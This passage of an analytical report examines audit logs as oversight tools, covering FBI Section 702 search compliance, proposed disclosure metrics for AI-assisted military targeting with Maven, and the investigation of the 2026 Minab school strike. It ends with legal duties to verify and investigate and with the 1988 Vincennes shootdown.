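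In April 2024 Congress made the written reason a legal requirement. The FBI must now record the search term, the date, the person searching and the facts that justify the search. Staff must also get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, except in emergencies. The law required the Justice Department to audit every search the FBI labelled as being about an American, until 20 April 2026 at the latest.

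During the year the inspector general reviewed, the FBI sent its logs each week to the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers had no direct access to the search systems. The lawyers looked for searches that lacked approval or good reasons, and questioned the employee if the record was unclear. An internal FBI audit office separately compared the searches with the approval forms. The division had to report every violation it found to the court, and reports of violations also went to Congress.

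### How the figures moved

The table combines the inspector general's figures with two others. The 2023 failure rate comes from the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*, and the latest number of searches comes from an FBI letter reported by The Record. The search count covers the year to November, while the failure rates come from reviews that covered slightly different periods and, before 2024, checked only samples.

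| Year | Searches about Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Under 1% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given |

A single investigation into foreign hackers accounts for much of the 2021 total. In the year after the 2024 law, the division reviewed 9,089 searches, including repeats, and found that 127 broke a rule. Officials often quote the resulting compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard itself, 37 contained typing errors, 13 left out limits on the search, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

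The inspector general thought the written reasons had probably helped, because they made staff think about the standard before searching and gave auditors something to assess. But the FBI made many changes within a few years. One of the most effective was a software change in mid-2021 that excluded Section 702 material from searches unless the user chose to include it. The number of searches of that material fell sharply immediately afterwards. Nobody has worked out how much of the improvement came from the audits.

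Penalties may have helped too, although the FBI rarely used them. Between June 2023 and November 2024 it ruled on more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. All six employees lost access to the material and had to retrain. One of them had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason.

The audits may also have discouraged legitimate searches, which could cause the FBI to miss threats. Several witnesses told the inspector general that some staff now avoided such searches because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline, which employees called "FISA jail". None of the staff who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, so this evidence is second-hand.

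A military organisation should take this risk seriously because it needs its intelligence staff to open more sources, whereas the FBI's overseers wanted fewer improper searches. If analysts expect to be questioned whenever they open a sensitive file, a log meant to encourage checking could lead them to check less. Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking about important sources that nobody opened rather than about ordinary reading.

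### The searches that nobody logged

Critics of the compliance figures point first to the participants filter, a tool that let FBI staff narrow a set of messages to those involving a particular person, who could be an American. The National Security Division learned of the filter in or around August 2024 and concluded that each use was a separate search. The system had not recorded those uses, so the division could not check them.

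The division's lawyers have sometimes found problems of this kind by watching FBI staff work, which reading logs could not replace. A tamper-evident log would not have helped here either. The FBI switched off the filter in early 2025, changed it to record each use as a search, and later switched it back on.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable, and that nobody should take the compliance rate at face value. The Justice Department thought that uses of the filter on Americans probably lacked the required approval and written reason. If, for example, staff had used the filter this way once for every nine logged searches, and none of those uses met the requirements, counting them would lower the compliance rate from 98.6% to about 89%.

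The objection is weaker against the figures for the legal standard. The division thought that most uses of the filter would have met that standard if the original search did, because they only narrowed its results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) is similarly favourable, drawing on a staff report from the government's privacy oversight board. It says officials did not originally regard filtering as a separate search, and that the FBI now records and restricts it. However, Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) points out that the board issued that report without a quorum.

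On 17 March 2026 the court issued another ruling on search filters, and the ruling was still secret in late October. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites press reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, and ordered the government to rebuild them. The Brennan Center says the NSA and CIA were reportedly using similar tools. The government missed a 13 September legal deadline to release the ruling or a summary, and EPIC has sued to obtain it.

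Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that reports a compliance rate of 98.9%. The rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as being about Americans and the Justice Department had reviewed. The fact sheet labels the rate accurately, but a reader who sees only "98.9% compliance" could easily think it covers every search.

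A wrong label can keep a logged search out of an audit. When the division examined 10,667 searches that FBI staff had marked as being about foreigners, it found 64 that were about Americans. It found them only because it also sampled searches outside the category that the law required it to audit. The inspector general relied on the division's judgments and did not recheck individual searches, so the published figures are less independent than two layers of oversight might suggest.

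The logs made the FBI's searches easier for a court and government lawyers to challenge, but they helped the people whose messages were searched much less, because most of them still had no way of knowing that there was a search to challenge. The 2024 law requires the FBI to tell members of Congress, with some exceptions, when it searches for their names, but it gave other Americans no similar right.

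### What an armed force could publish

Officials have said how many people use the Maven Smart System and how many targets it helped US forces strike. Those figures do not measure how often users open the sources behind an AI statement or how often anyone reviews the logs. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or any other military has published either number.

Secrecy is not a complete answer, since the US government already publishes yearly totals of searches under a classified surveillance programme. A military release could be similarly short, and would need only five sets of numbers:

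- **Volume:** how many AI-assisted products and target nominations staff completed, and how many they rejected.
- **Source opening:** the share in which someone opened the source behind the main claim before approval, given separately for analysts, reviewers and commanders.
- **Accuracy:** the share of main claims that the sources did not support, in a random sample graded by people outside the unit.
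- **Log review:** how many decisions outsiders examined in the logs, how many of those they chose at random, and how many they got corrected.
- **Missing records:** how many known strikes or issued products had no complete log entry.

The second number would attract the most attention but could mislead if it appeared alone. Suppose analysts at one headquarters open the main source for 90% of their products, and 6% of their main claims turn out to be unsupported. At another, analysts open the main source for 50%, and 2% of their main claims are unsupported. The first headquarters looks more careful, but a smaller share of the second's claims is false or unproven. The second may have a better system, easier questions, or analysts who know which sources need rechecking. Publishing both numbers would at least prompt someone to ask why the results differ.

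The last number avoids the problem with the FBI's filter, as long as reviewers start from a separate list of strikes or products and look for each one in the log.

Reviewing every entry, as the Justice Department did for searches labelled as being about Americans, would be impractical on a platform as large as Maven. If each of Maven's 100,000 users asked one question a day, they would generate as many queries in just over two hours as the department reviewed in a year. The FBI's internal audit office, which checked the same searches, had more than a dozen vacant posts.

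A random sample would be enough to estimate how often products contain unsupported main claims. If outside reviewers graded 300 products and found no such claims, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. Finding none in a sample of 30 would rule out only rates above roughly 10%, so the release should also give the sample size.

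## The Minab school strike: a correction that never reached the target database

Usage figures describe what people do on average, but an investigation of a single decision can show where a piece of evidence stopped before reaching the people who needed it. The clearest public example is the US missile strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

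Counts of the dead differ. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that the strike killed at least 123 children and that no American targeting error this century has killed more.

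The US government has published no findings. Officials have confirmed on the record that an investigation exists but have said little about its contents. Outsiders can check a good deal about the site using satellite images, videos and the school's website. But almost everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN or the New York Times. Many other outlets have repeated these accounts, which can make them look better confirmed than they are.

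The timeline below marks the kind of evidence supporting each event. It draws on Straight Arrow News, Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and a naval base share one compound | Satellite images |
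| By 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance divide them | Satellite images |
| By 2018 | A football pitch, play markings and painted walls are visible | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes at the site | Leaked |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several times without correcting the target database | Leaked |
| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings about old target records | Leaked |
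| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds | Leaked; images and video also indicate an air strike |
| April 2026 | An outside general submits an investigation report to US Central Command | Leaked |

### The note from 2019

The compound belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times reports that when the war began, the school was still fewer than 100 yards from the naval base but had its own website and was active on social media. Anyone looking for the school could therefore have found it online.

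According to the Los Angeles Times, an American intelligence analyst examining possible future targets noticed that the site had changed. The analyst entered remarks in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop strike targets. Nobody passed the information to commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

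The wording of the note is not public. Anyone who read it should have questioned the target if the analyst wrote that the building appeared to be a school, but if the analyst mentioned only that a wall had gone up, a reader would still have had to work out why it was built.

The note survived, and investigators found it about seven years later, much longer than the one year for which Directive 206 normally requires agencies to keep unstable sources. Investigators who already knew that something had gone wrong could therefore trace the correction, but nothing in the target record led planners to it.

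### An ageing database and its late replacement

The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on staff to enter information by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for it and its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate more of the work.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies" and being "unable to meet current needs". Six years later, MIDB and MARS are both in use. According to a non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that Bloomberg reviewed, the move to MARS is years behind schedule and MIDB remains the authority for targeting. It also states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" to connect the many systems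 involved in targeting.

People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB, so someone had to enter corrections in MIDB by hand. The DIA did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the database or the mislabelled school, and said that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources.

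The doctrine also describes MIDB as the national database for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. One outdated entry could therefore put a building on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list. That this happened at Minab is an inference, but two safeguards that use the same database are weaker than they look because one error can make both fail.

Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. Former officials said that some records for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them. From 2017 the agencies updated the records for several thousand North Korean targets, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the most important records alone took more than a year.

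### Warnings and optional vetting

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a July 2026 CNN report that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged old information that staff needed to verify again. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including data on the IRGC facility beside the school, was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat targets first and left many fixed sites until later.

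That order of work is defensible, since a mobile missile launcher can move within an hour and fire back. But a building's use can change while its location stays the same, and a strike based on an old record will then hit the recorded coordinates for a reason that no longer applies.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If it is true, commanders knew that some records were old, though apparently not that one of the buildings was a school, so a lack of information was only part of the failure.

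As a further check, once a command has assembled a target list, the joint-force commander may order target vetting, which the doctrine calls an "optional process". Officials then review any disagreement about what a target is, along with any new imagery. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a campaign. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed targets before the war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it remains unclear whether this review included vetting.

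Vetting might have missed the analyst's disagreement because the note was in a separate tool. A new image would have been more likely to help. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years.

According to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's investigation, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders examined the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. If they all started from the same record, their agreement added little evidence that the classification was correct, in the same way that a hundred reports from Curveball added little to the first one.

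### What AI did and did not do

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times the daily average officials later gave for the first 38 days. It used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which by then included Anthropic's Claude model. Military Times, drawing on the Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and ranked targets by importance. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

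None of this establishes that AI selected the school. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer, says officers at Central Command created the coordinates for this strike from outdated DIA data. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists" of targets, which suggests that at least some targets were selected before the opening day. Maven could still have given the site a priority or carried it through the approval process. Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had a role, citing the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

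Officials who described the internal investigation to Bloomberg made the most specific claim about AI. They said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Their account of this finding was leaked, and the public cannot yet compare it with the investigators' own words.

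If this account is accurate, it describes an unusual kind of automation bias. In most experiments, people accept a wrong answer from a machine. At Minab, staff may have assumed that the software had checked the target and found no problem because it gave no warning, when it had not run the check. An interface could reduce this risk by showing which checks the software has and has not run on each target.

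Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is fair on the available record, since the DIA maintains the database and the error was years old. But it is less satisfying as an account of the whole system, because Maven's main selling point is that it brings many sources together on one screen, and a hurried officer could reasonably assume that it compares them. It is unclear whether Maven had access to the tool that held the analyst's note. If it did not, cross-checking inside Maven could not have found the contradiction.

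Former military officials have blamed people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Analysts missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

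This argument is persuasive about where the error began. But people also make a mistake when they rely on software for a check it does not perform, and the software's design and marketing can make that mistake more likely. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a think-tank audience that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer".

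### What a source link would have shown

Suppose Maven had displayed the statement "This building is part of an IRGC naval facility" with a link to the MIDB entry. An officer who opened the link would have found an official record that matched the statement. The citation would have been accurate, but it would have failed at the second of the five steps from a link to a stopped error, because it did not lead to the evidence that mattered.

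A link to the underlying image might have worked better. If the military's imagery was seven years old in February 2026, it dated from about 2019, and commercial images from 2018 already showed the football pitch and play markings. The image planners were using may therefore have shown signs of a school, which suggests that the written classification was more out of date than the image. This is an inference from two separate reports, and the military's image may have been less clear or may have centred on the base next door.

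An officer would also have needed a reason to look. Imagery specialists did review the target, but a person who expects to see a naval facility may mistake a painted yard for a parade ground. A link that showed the image of the building with the question "What is this building used for now?" would probably have been more useful than one that showed it with the use already recorded for it.

### Dates, contrary reports and alerts

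The simplest extra feature is a date, but the date of the last review alone could have made the Minab record look more current than it was, because staff reportedly reviewed the building several times after 2019. A better display would show three dates: when someone last edited the entry, when the newest image behind it was taken, and when anyone last confirmed how people were using the building. The third date, which may have been blank, would have been the most revealing at Minab.

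Age warnings have a different weakness. If much of the database is old, most targets will carry a warning, and commanders will learn little from any one of them. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets have an age warning and five of the 600 are really civilian sites, so only one warning in 120 marks a civilian site. A second kind of alert appears only where an analyst has recorded contrary evidence. If it marks 20 targets and three of them are civilian sites, the rate is about one in seven. A commander in a hurry would have far more reason to stop for the second kind of alert.

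That alert would work only if the two systems shared a reference for each place. The military already gives every potential target an entry in its "basic encyclopedia", according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. In principle, software could attach a remark made in any imagery tool to that entry and mark the classification as disputed until somebody answered the remark. If the reference was missing, the software could match coordinates instead, but it would sometimes attach a remark about a school to the base beside it.

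An alert of this kind would have appeared in 2019, when nobody was in a rush, and again at each later review, so several people would have had to resolve or dismiss it. CISpaces, the argument-mapping tool for analysts, already does something similar by counting unanswered questions against a claim.

Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also check targets against public information, such as Google Maps, and flag anything odd for a person to review. The Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June 2026. Such a check would take few resources and would probably have caught this error, but an adversary who knew about it could list a missile depot as a school. The software should therefore prompt a closer look, and a person with other evidence should make the decision.

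After the attack, Palantir built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence", in the words of a Bloomberg source, and to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This shows that the company thought such checks were feasible, but not how many errors the new tools find, how many false alarms they raise, or whether they can search the tools that MIDB cannot.

Even a good alert can be ignored, as CNN's sources say happened here. The FBI had a similar problem getting written reasons for its searches, and made progress once its software blocked any search without one. A targeting system could likewise require a commander who overrides a warning to record why. "No time to obtain a new image" would at least be a clear reason, and an investigator could count how often commanders gave it. In an emergency, the extra step could lead to deaths on the commander's own side, so the software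 would need an exception, which people under pressure would be tempted to overuse.

### Time and staff

According to officials cited by The New Indian Express, talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. This work would normally have taken much longer.

If a basic check (opening a recent image, searching a public map and looking for contrary remarks) takes half an hour, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working 12-hour days could finish in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks. The half-hour is an assumption, and a difficult site would take much longer, but a light check of every target looks possible in the time available if enough people are assigned to it.

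Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the Pentagon once had about 200 people working on civilian harm, roughly 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and that the administration eliminated about 90% of the mission. Most commands then had no more than one adviser. Central Command later refilled a few of its posts.

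Nobody can know whether a full team would have noticed the school. Its members would have had the same few days to check many targets, and they might have started from the same database. But their job was to ask who might be inside or near a building, and nobody else in the chain seems to have made that their priority. A feature that displays contrary evidence is less useful if the people most likely to look at it are gone.

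The shortage of specialists goes back further. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Lack of time explains why the error went uncorrected in the last few days before the strike much better than it explains why it went uncorrected for the previous seven years. The analyst wrote the note in peacetime, and the later reviews were presumably routine. Central Command's haste removed the last chances to catch the error, but the agencies had already had several chances to correct it.

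### The report that has not come out

Within a week of the strike, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. According to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, it was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

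Anonymous officials say the general submitted the report in April 2026. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A US official later told CNN that more time was needed to examine the failures because they went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish an interim account.

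After a notable strike, the military normally carries out a three-stage battle damage assessment. The first two stages cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab by early July. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, partly because the agencies that would normally take part might have had a role in the strike.

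The official has a point about independence, because the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But Cohen's sources also said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews and let only a handful of officers see it. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use the findings to check their own records.

Speaking about the investigation, President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. He also acknowledged that old intelligence or a US mistake may have caused the strike. The military's strike records could probably resolve any doubt about the fragments, but those records are not public.

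In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" If the leaked accounts are right, the Pentagon could truthfully answer yes to the second question, because several people reviewed the target. It would be more useful to ask what each reviewer opened, how old that material was, and whether the reviewer saw the warnings. An operation log could show this if it recorded what people viewed as well as what they approved. It is not clear from the published accounts what Maven's log contains or whether investigators used it.

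On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 24 July, Senator Kaine sent the letter about the target lists and the concern raised in 2019. On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab partly supports their concern because human approval did not stop the strike, although the error began with people.

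In mid-October The Straits Times reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The officials it cited said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said it was still going on. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school.

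Two draft provisions would force the Pentagon to hand over the final report on Minab. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require it within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of reports on other cases of civilian harm. The Pentagon could postpone the House deadline because it decides when the report is complete. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike, or from the day the investigating general submitted the report, would be harder to postpone. Negotiators were still working on a final text in October.

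As of 5 December 2026, a month after the elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes further civilian deaths in the same province and says the military has reportedly chosen to delay investigations into other strikes.

The Pentagon can share findings without publishing everything, as it did in another case from the same war. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three of their families on its investigation, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. One briefing lasted about three hours. Relatives were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability, but they could question a general in person. No comparable briefing for the Minab families has come to light.

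Pressure on the Pentagon may grow in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops* reports that they have signalled they will investigate the conduct of the war. They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which could cover the report, the database's edit history, the alerts and Maven's log.

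## Other disputed decisions, and who was allowed to see the records

A congressional subpoena could reveal what Maven recorded about Minab, but whether Congress issues one depends on who controls it. Regardless of who is in office, the law of armed conflict requires attackers to check their targets and states to investigate credible allegations that their forces broke the law. It does not clearly require them to keep a record of each decision, let alone show it to anyone.

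### Checking a target before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol. But it accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

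What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. A crew under fire may only have time to glance at a screen, while staff who have had a building on file for years can order a new image. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites a review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign prepared for the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The review stressed that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. The duty therefore starts long before anyone approves a strike. Kumar also points to the argument that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for a senior one. For example, no officer preparing the opening strikes on Iran could have replaced the target database, but the Pentagon could have.

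Article 57 does not mention records, and a force that verified a target carefully but wrote nothing down would still have met its duty. One could argue that the article implies records, since nobody can later judge what was feasible without knowing what information the attackers had, how old it was and how long they had to check it. But this shows only that a log is good evidence of compliance.

Völkerrechtsblog's article argues that commanders who rely on AI must also assess whether the system is reliable. A human decision-maker is not enough if an opaque or poorly tested system has filtered the information behind the decision. This is persuasive, although a commander can't test a model during a campaign. The people who buy and test the system would have to do most of that work and tell commanders how often it is wrong about particular kinds of target. A source link can help with the other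 half of the duty, because an officer who opens it can check the target without understanding the model.

### Investigating afterwards

*When Intelligence Fails*, an article in the American online national-security law journal Just Security, sets out the duty to investigate. Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual also requires investigations, and an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff makes reporting and investigating possible violations mandatory. The article concludes that a "publicly disclosed investigation is not optional". The rules it cites do not support the requirement of public disclosure, because they concern investigating and reporting, and a report can go up the chain of command without becoming public.

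European human rights law comes closer to giving families a right to see the evidence. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, an investigation must be effective and involve the next of kin as far as their legitimate interests require. The leading military case is Hanan v. Germany, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2021.

The case concerned an air strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, in September 2009. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank, and villagers came to siphon off the fuel. A German colonel ordered American jets to bomb the tankers. The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12 and 8.

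Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the court's account of the records. German prosecutors had video from the aircraft and radio traffic between the pilots and the command centre. They also learned that a captain had put at least seven calls through to an informant to confirm that only insurgents were present. The prosecutors found that all this evidence fitted the colonel's account of what he had believed and closed the case.

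The records were much better evidence of what the colonel believed than of who died. The video showed people around the tankers, but insurgents and civilians dressed alike. All of the informant's reports had come through one captain, and a tamper-evident log of that night would have preserved the informant's mistake without correcting it. The prosecutors thought that about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, while Germany made payments for 91 deaths and the United Nations mission in Afghanistan listed 109.

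Hanan also complained about access to information. According to his submissions in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany*, he asked for the investigation file on 12 April 2010. The prosecutors closed the investigation four days later, and his lawyer received the file in September. He argued that relatives could not effectively challenge such a decision when the information about military decision-making was classified or inaccessible.

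The judges held that Germany had to investigate because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its soldiers, and because both German and international law obliged it to investigate them. Just Security's analysis of the case calls this a "detachable obligation", meaning that a state can owe a proper investigation even if the court has no jurisdiction over the killing itself. But the judges unanimously found no violation of Article 2, as Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021) records. They noted that a parliamentary inquiry had already given the strike a high level of public scrutiny. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), the human rights group ECCHR says it is disappointed with the result but calls the ruling significant for military operations abroad.

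The ruling gives families a fairly strong claim to an investigation, but a much weaker claim to see the evidence early enough to affect the outcome. It matters for Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, but the United States is not a party to the convention.

### The law applied to Minab

*When Intelligence Fails*, published in March 2026 within weeks of the strike, treats the legality of the strike, the possibility of a war crime and the guilt of individuals as separate questions. The school was a civilian object, so an attack directed at it was on its face a violation, although US doctrine allows for a reasonable belief held in good faith. Failing to verify the building's current use would be a separate violation of the duty to take precautions. The article doubts that years-old data could meet that standard for a fixed site whose civilian features were visible in unclassified images.

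It considers a war crimes prosecution unlikely, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Dereliction of duty under US military law is a more realistic charge because it covers negligence, but prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular service member.

Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, gives more weight to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. Scholars disagree about how far this extends, and US military lawyers generally take "wilful" to mean deliberate. In April more than 100 US-based experts said the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

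These standards depend on different facts, so a log could matter a great deal under one and hardly at all under another. The last column of the table is inferred from the legal tests.

| Finding | What investigators must establish | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take precautions | A further check was feasible and nobody made it | Dates of images and entries; time and staff available |
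| Dereliction of duty | A particular person neglected a duty they knew or should have known about | Task assignments; names of those who reviewed the entry |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead | Alerts shown, opened and overridden |
| Intent | Someone knew that the building was a school | Notes and messages that person had read |

In March there was no public evidence that anyone had warned commanders. According to the Just Security article, it would be difficult to hold a commander criminally responsible without a specific warning that the site was misclassified. CNN later reported that alerts had been bypassed, but these only partly amount to such a warning, because they reportedly concerned old intelligence and did not identify a school. Whether a commander was negligent or reckless could therefore depend on the alert's exact wording and who saw it. This also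 gives armed forces a reason to keep less detailed logs, since detailed ones may incriminate careless officers as well as clear careful ones.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which the mission considered a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also reported that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the leaked accounts of an outdated entry for a naval base, unless planners had both the intelligence and the outdated entry. The target file would probably settle the question. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission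 could have said more to make its case convincing.

Other Just Security articles separate the legality of the strike from what should follow from it. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine whether the available evidence establishes a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and discuss US accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that this body of law is not suited to providing the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Secrecy makes that clarity even harder to provide, because legality depends largely on what the attackers knew and could have found out, and they hold most of that evidence.

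### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Four older or smaller disputes are further along than Minab, so readers can follow what happened once somebody read the records. Three are military cases that did not involve generative AI, and the fourth is a police case involving it.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

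The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar tracking with weapons control, had recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the tapes with the crew's statements and found that the airliner had been climbing steadily since take-off, inside a commercial air corridor, and transmitting a civilian identification code. The Pentagon had at first repeated the crew's account to the press. It published an edited version of Fogarty's report on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the shooting.

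This is probably the best historical argument for operation logs. Honest witnesses under stress remembered something that had not happened, and without the tapes their account might have gone uncorrected. But the same data had been available on the ship during the attack. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had a few minutes, during a gunfight, to read the altitude as a number on a small screen and notice how it changed.

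The Navy disciplined nobody. Fogarty's findings led to recommendations on display design and to a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

The published report also left out that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired, which US officials did not openly acknowledge until the early 1990s. The tapes resolved the dispute about the airliner's path, but the Pentagon still chose which other facts to release.

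### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

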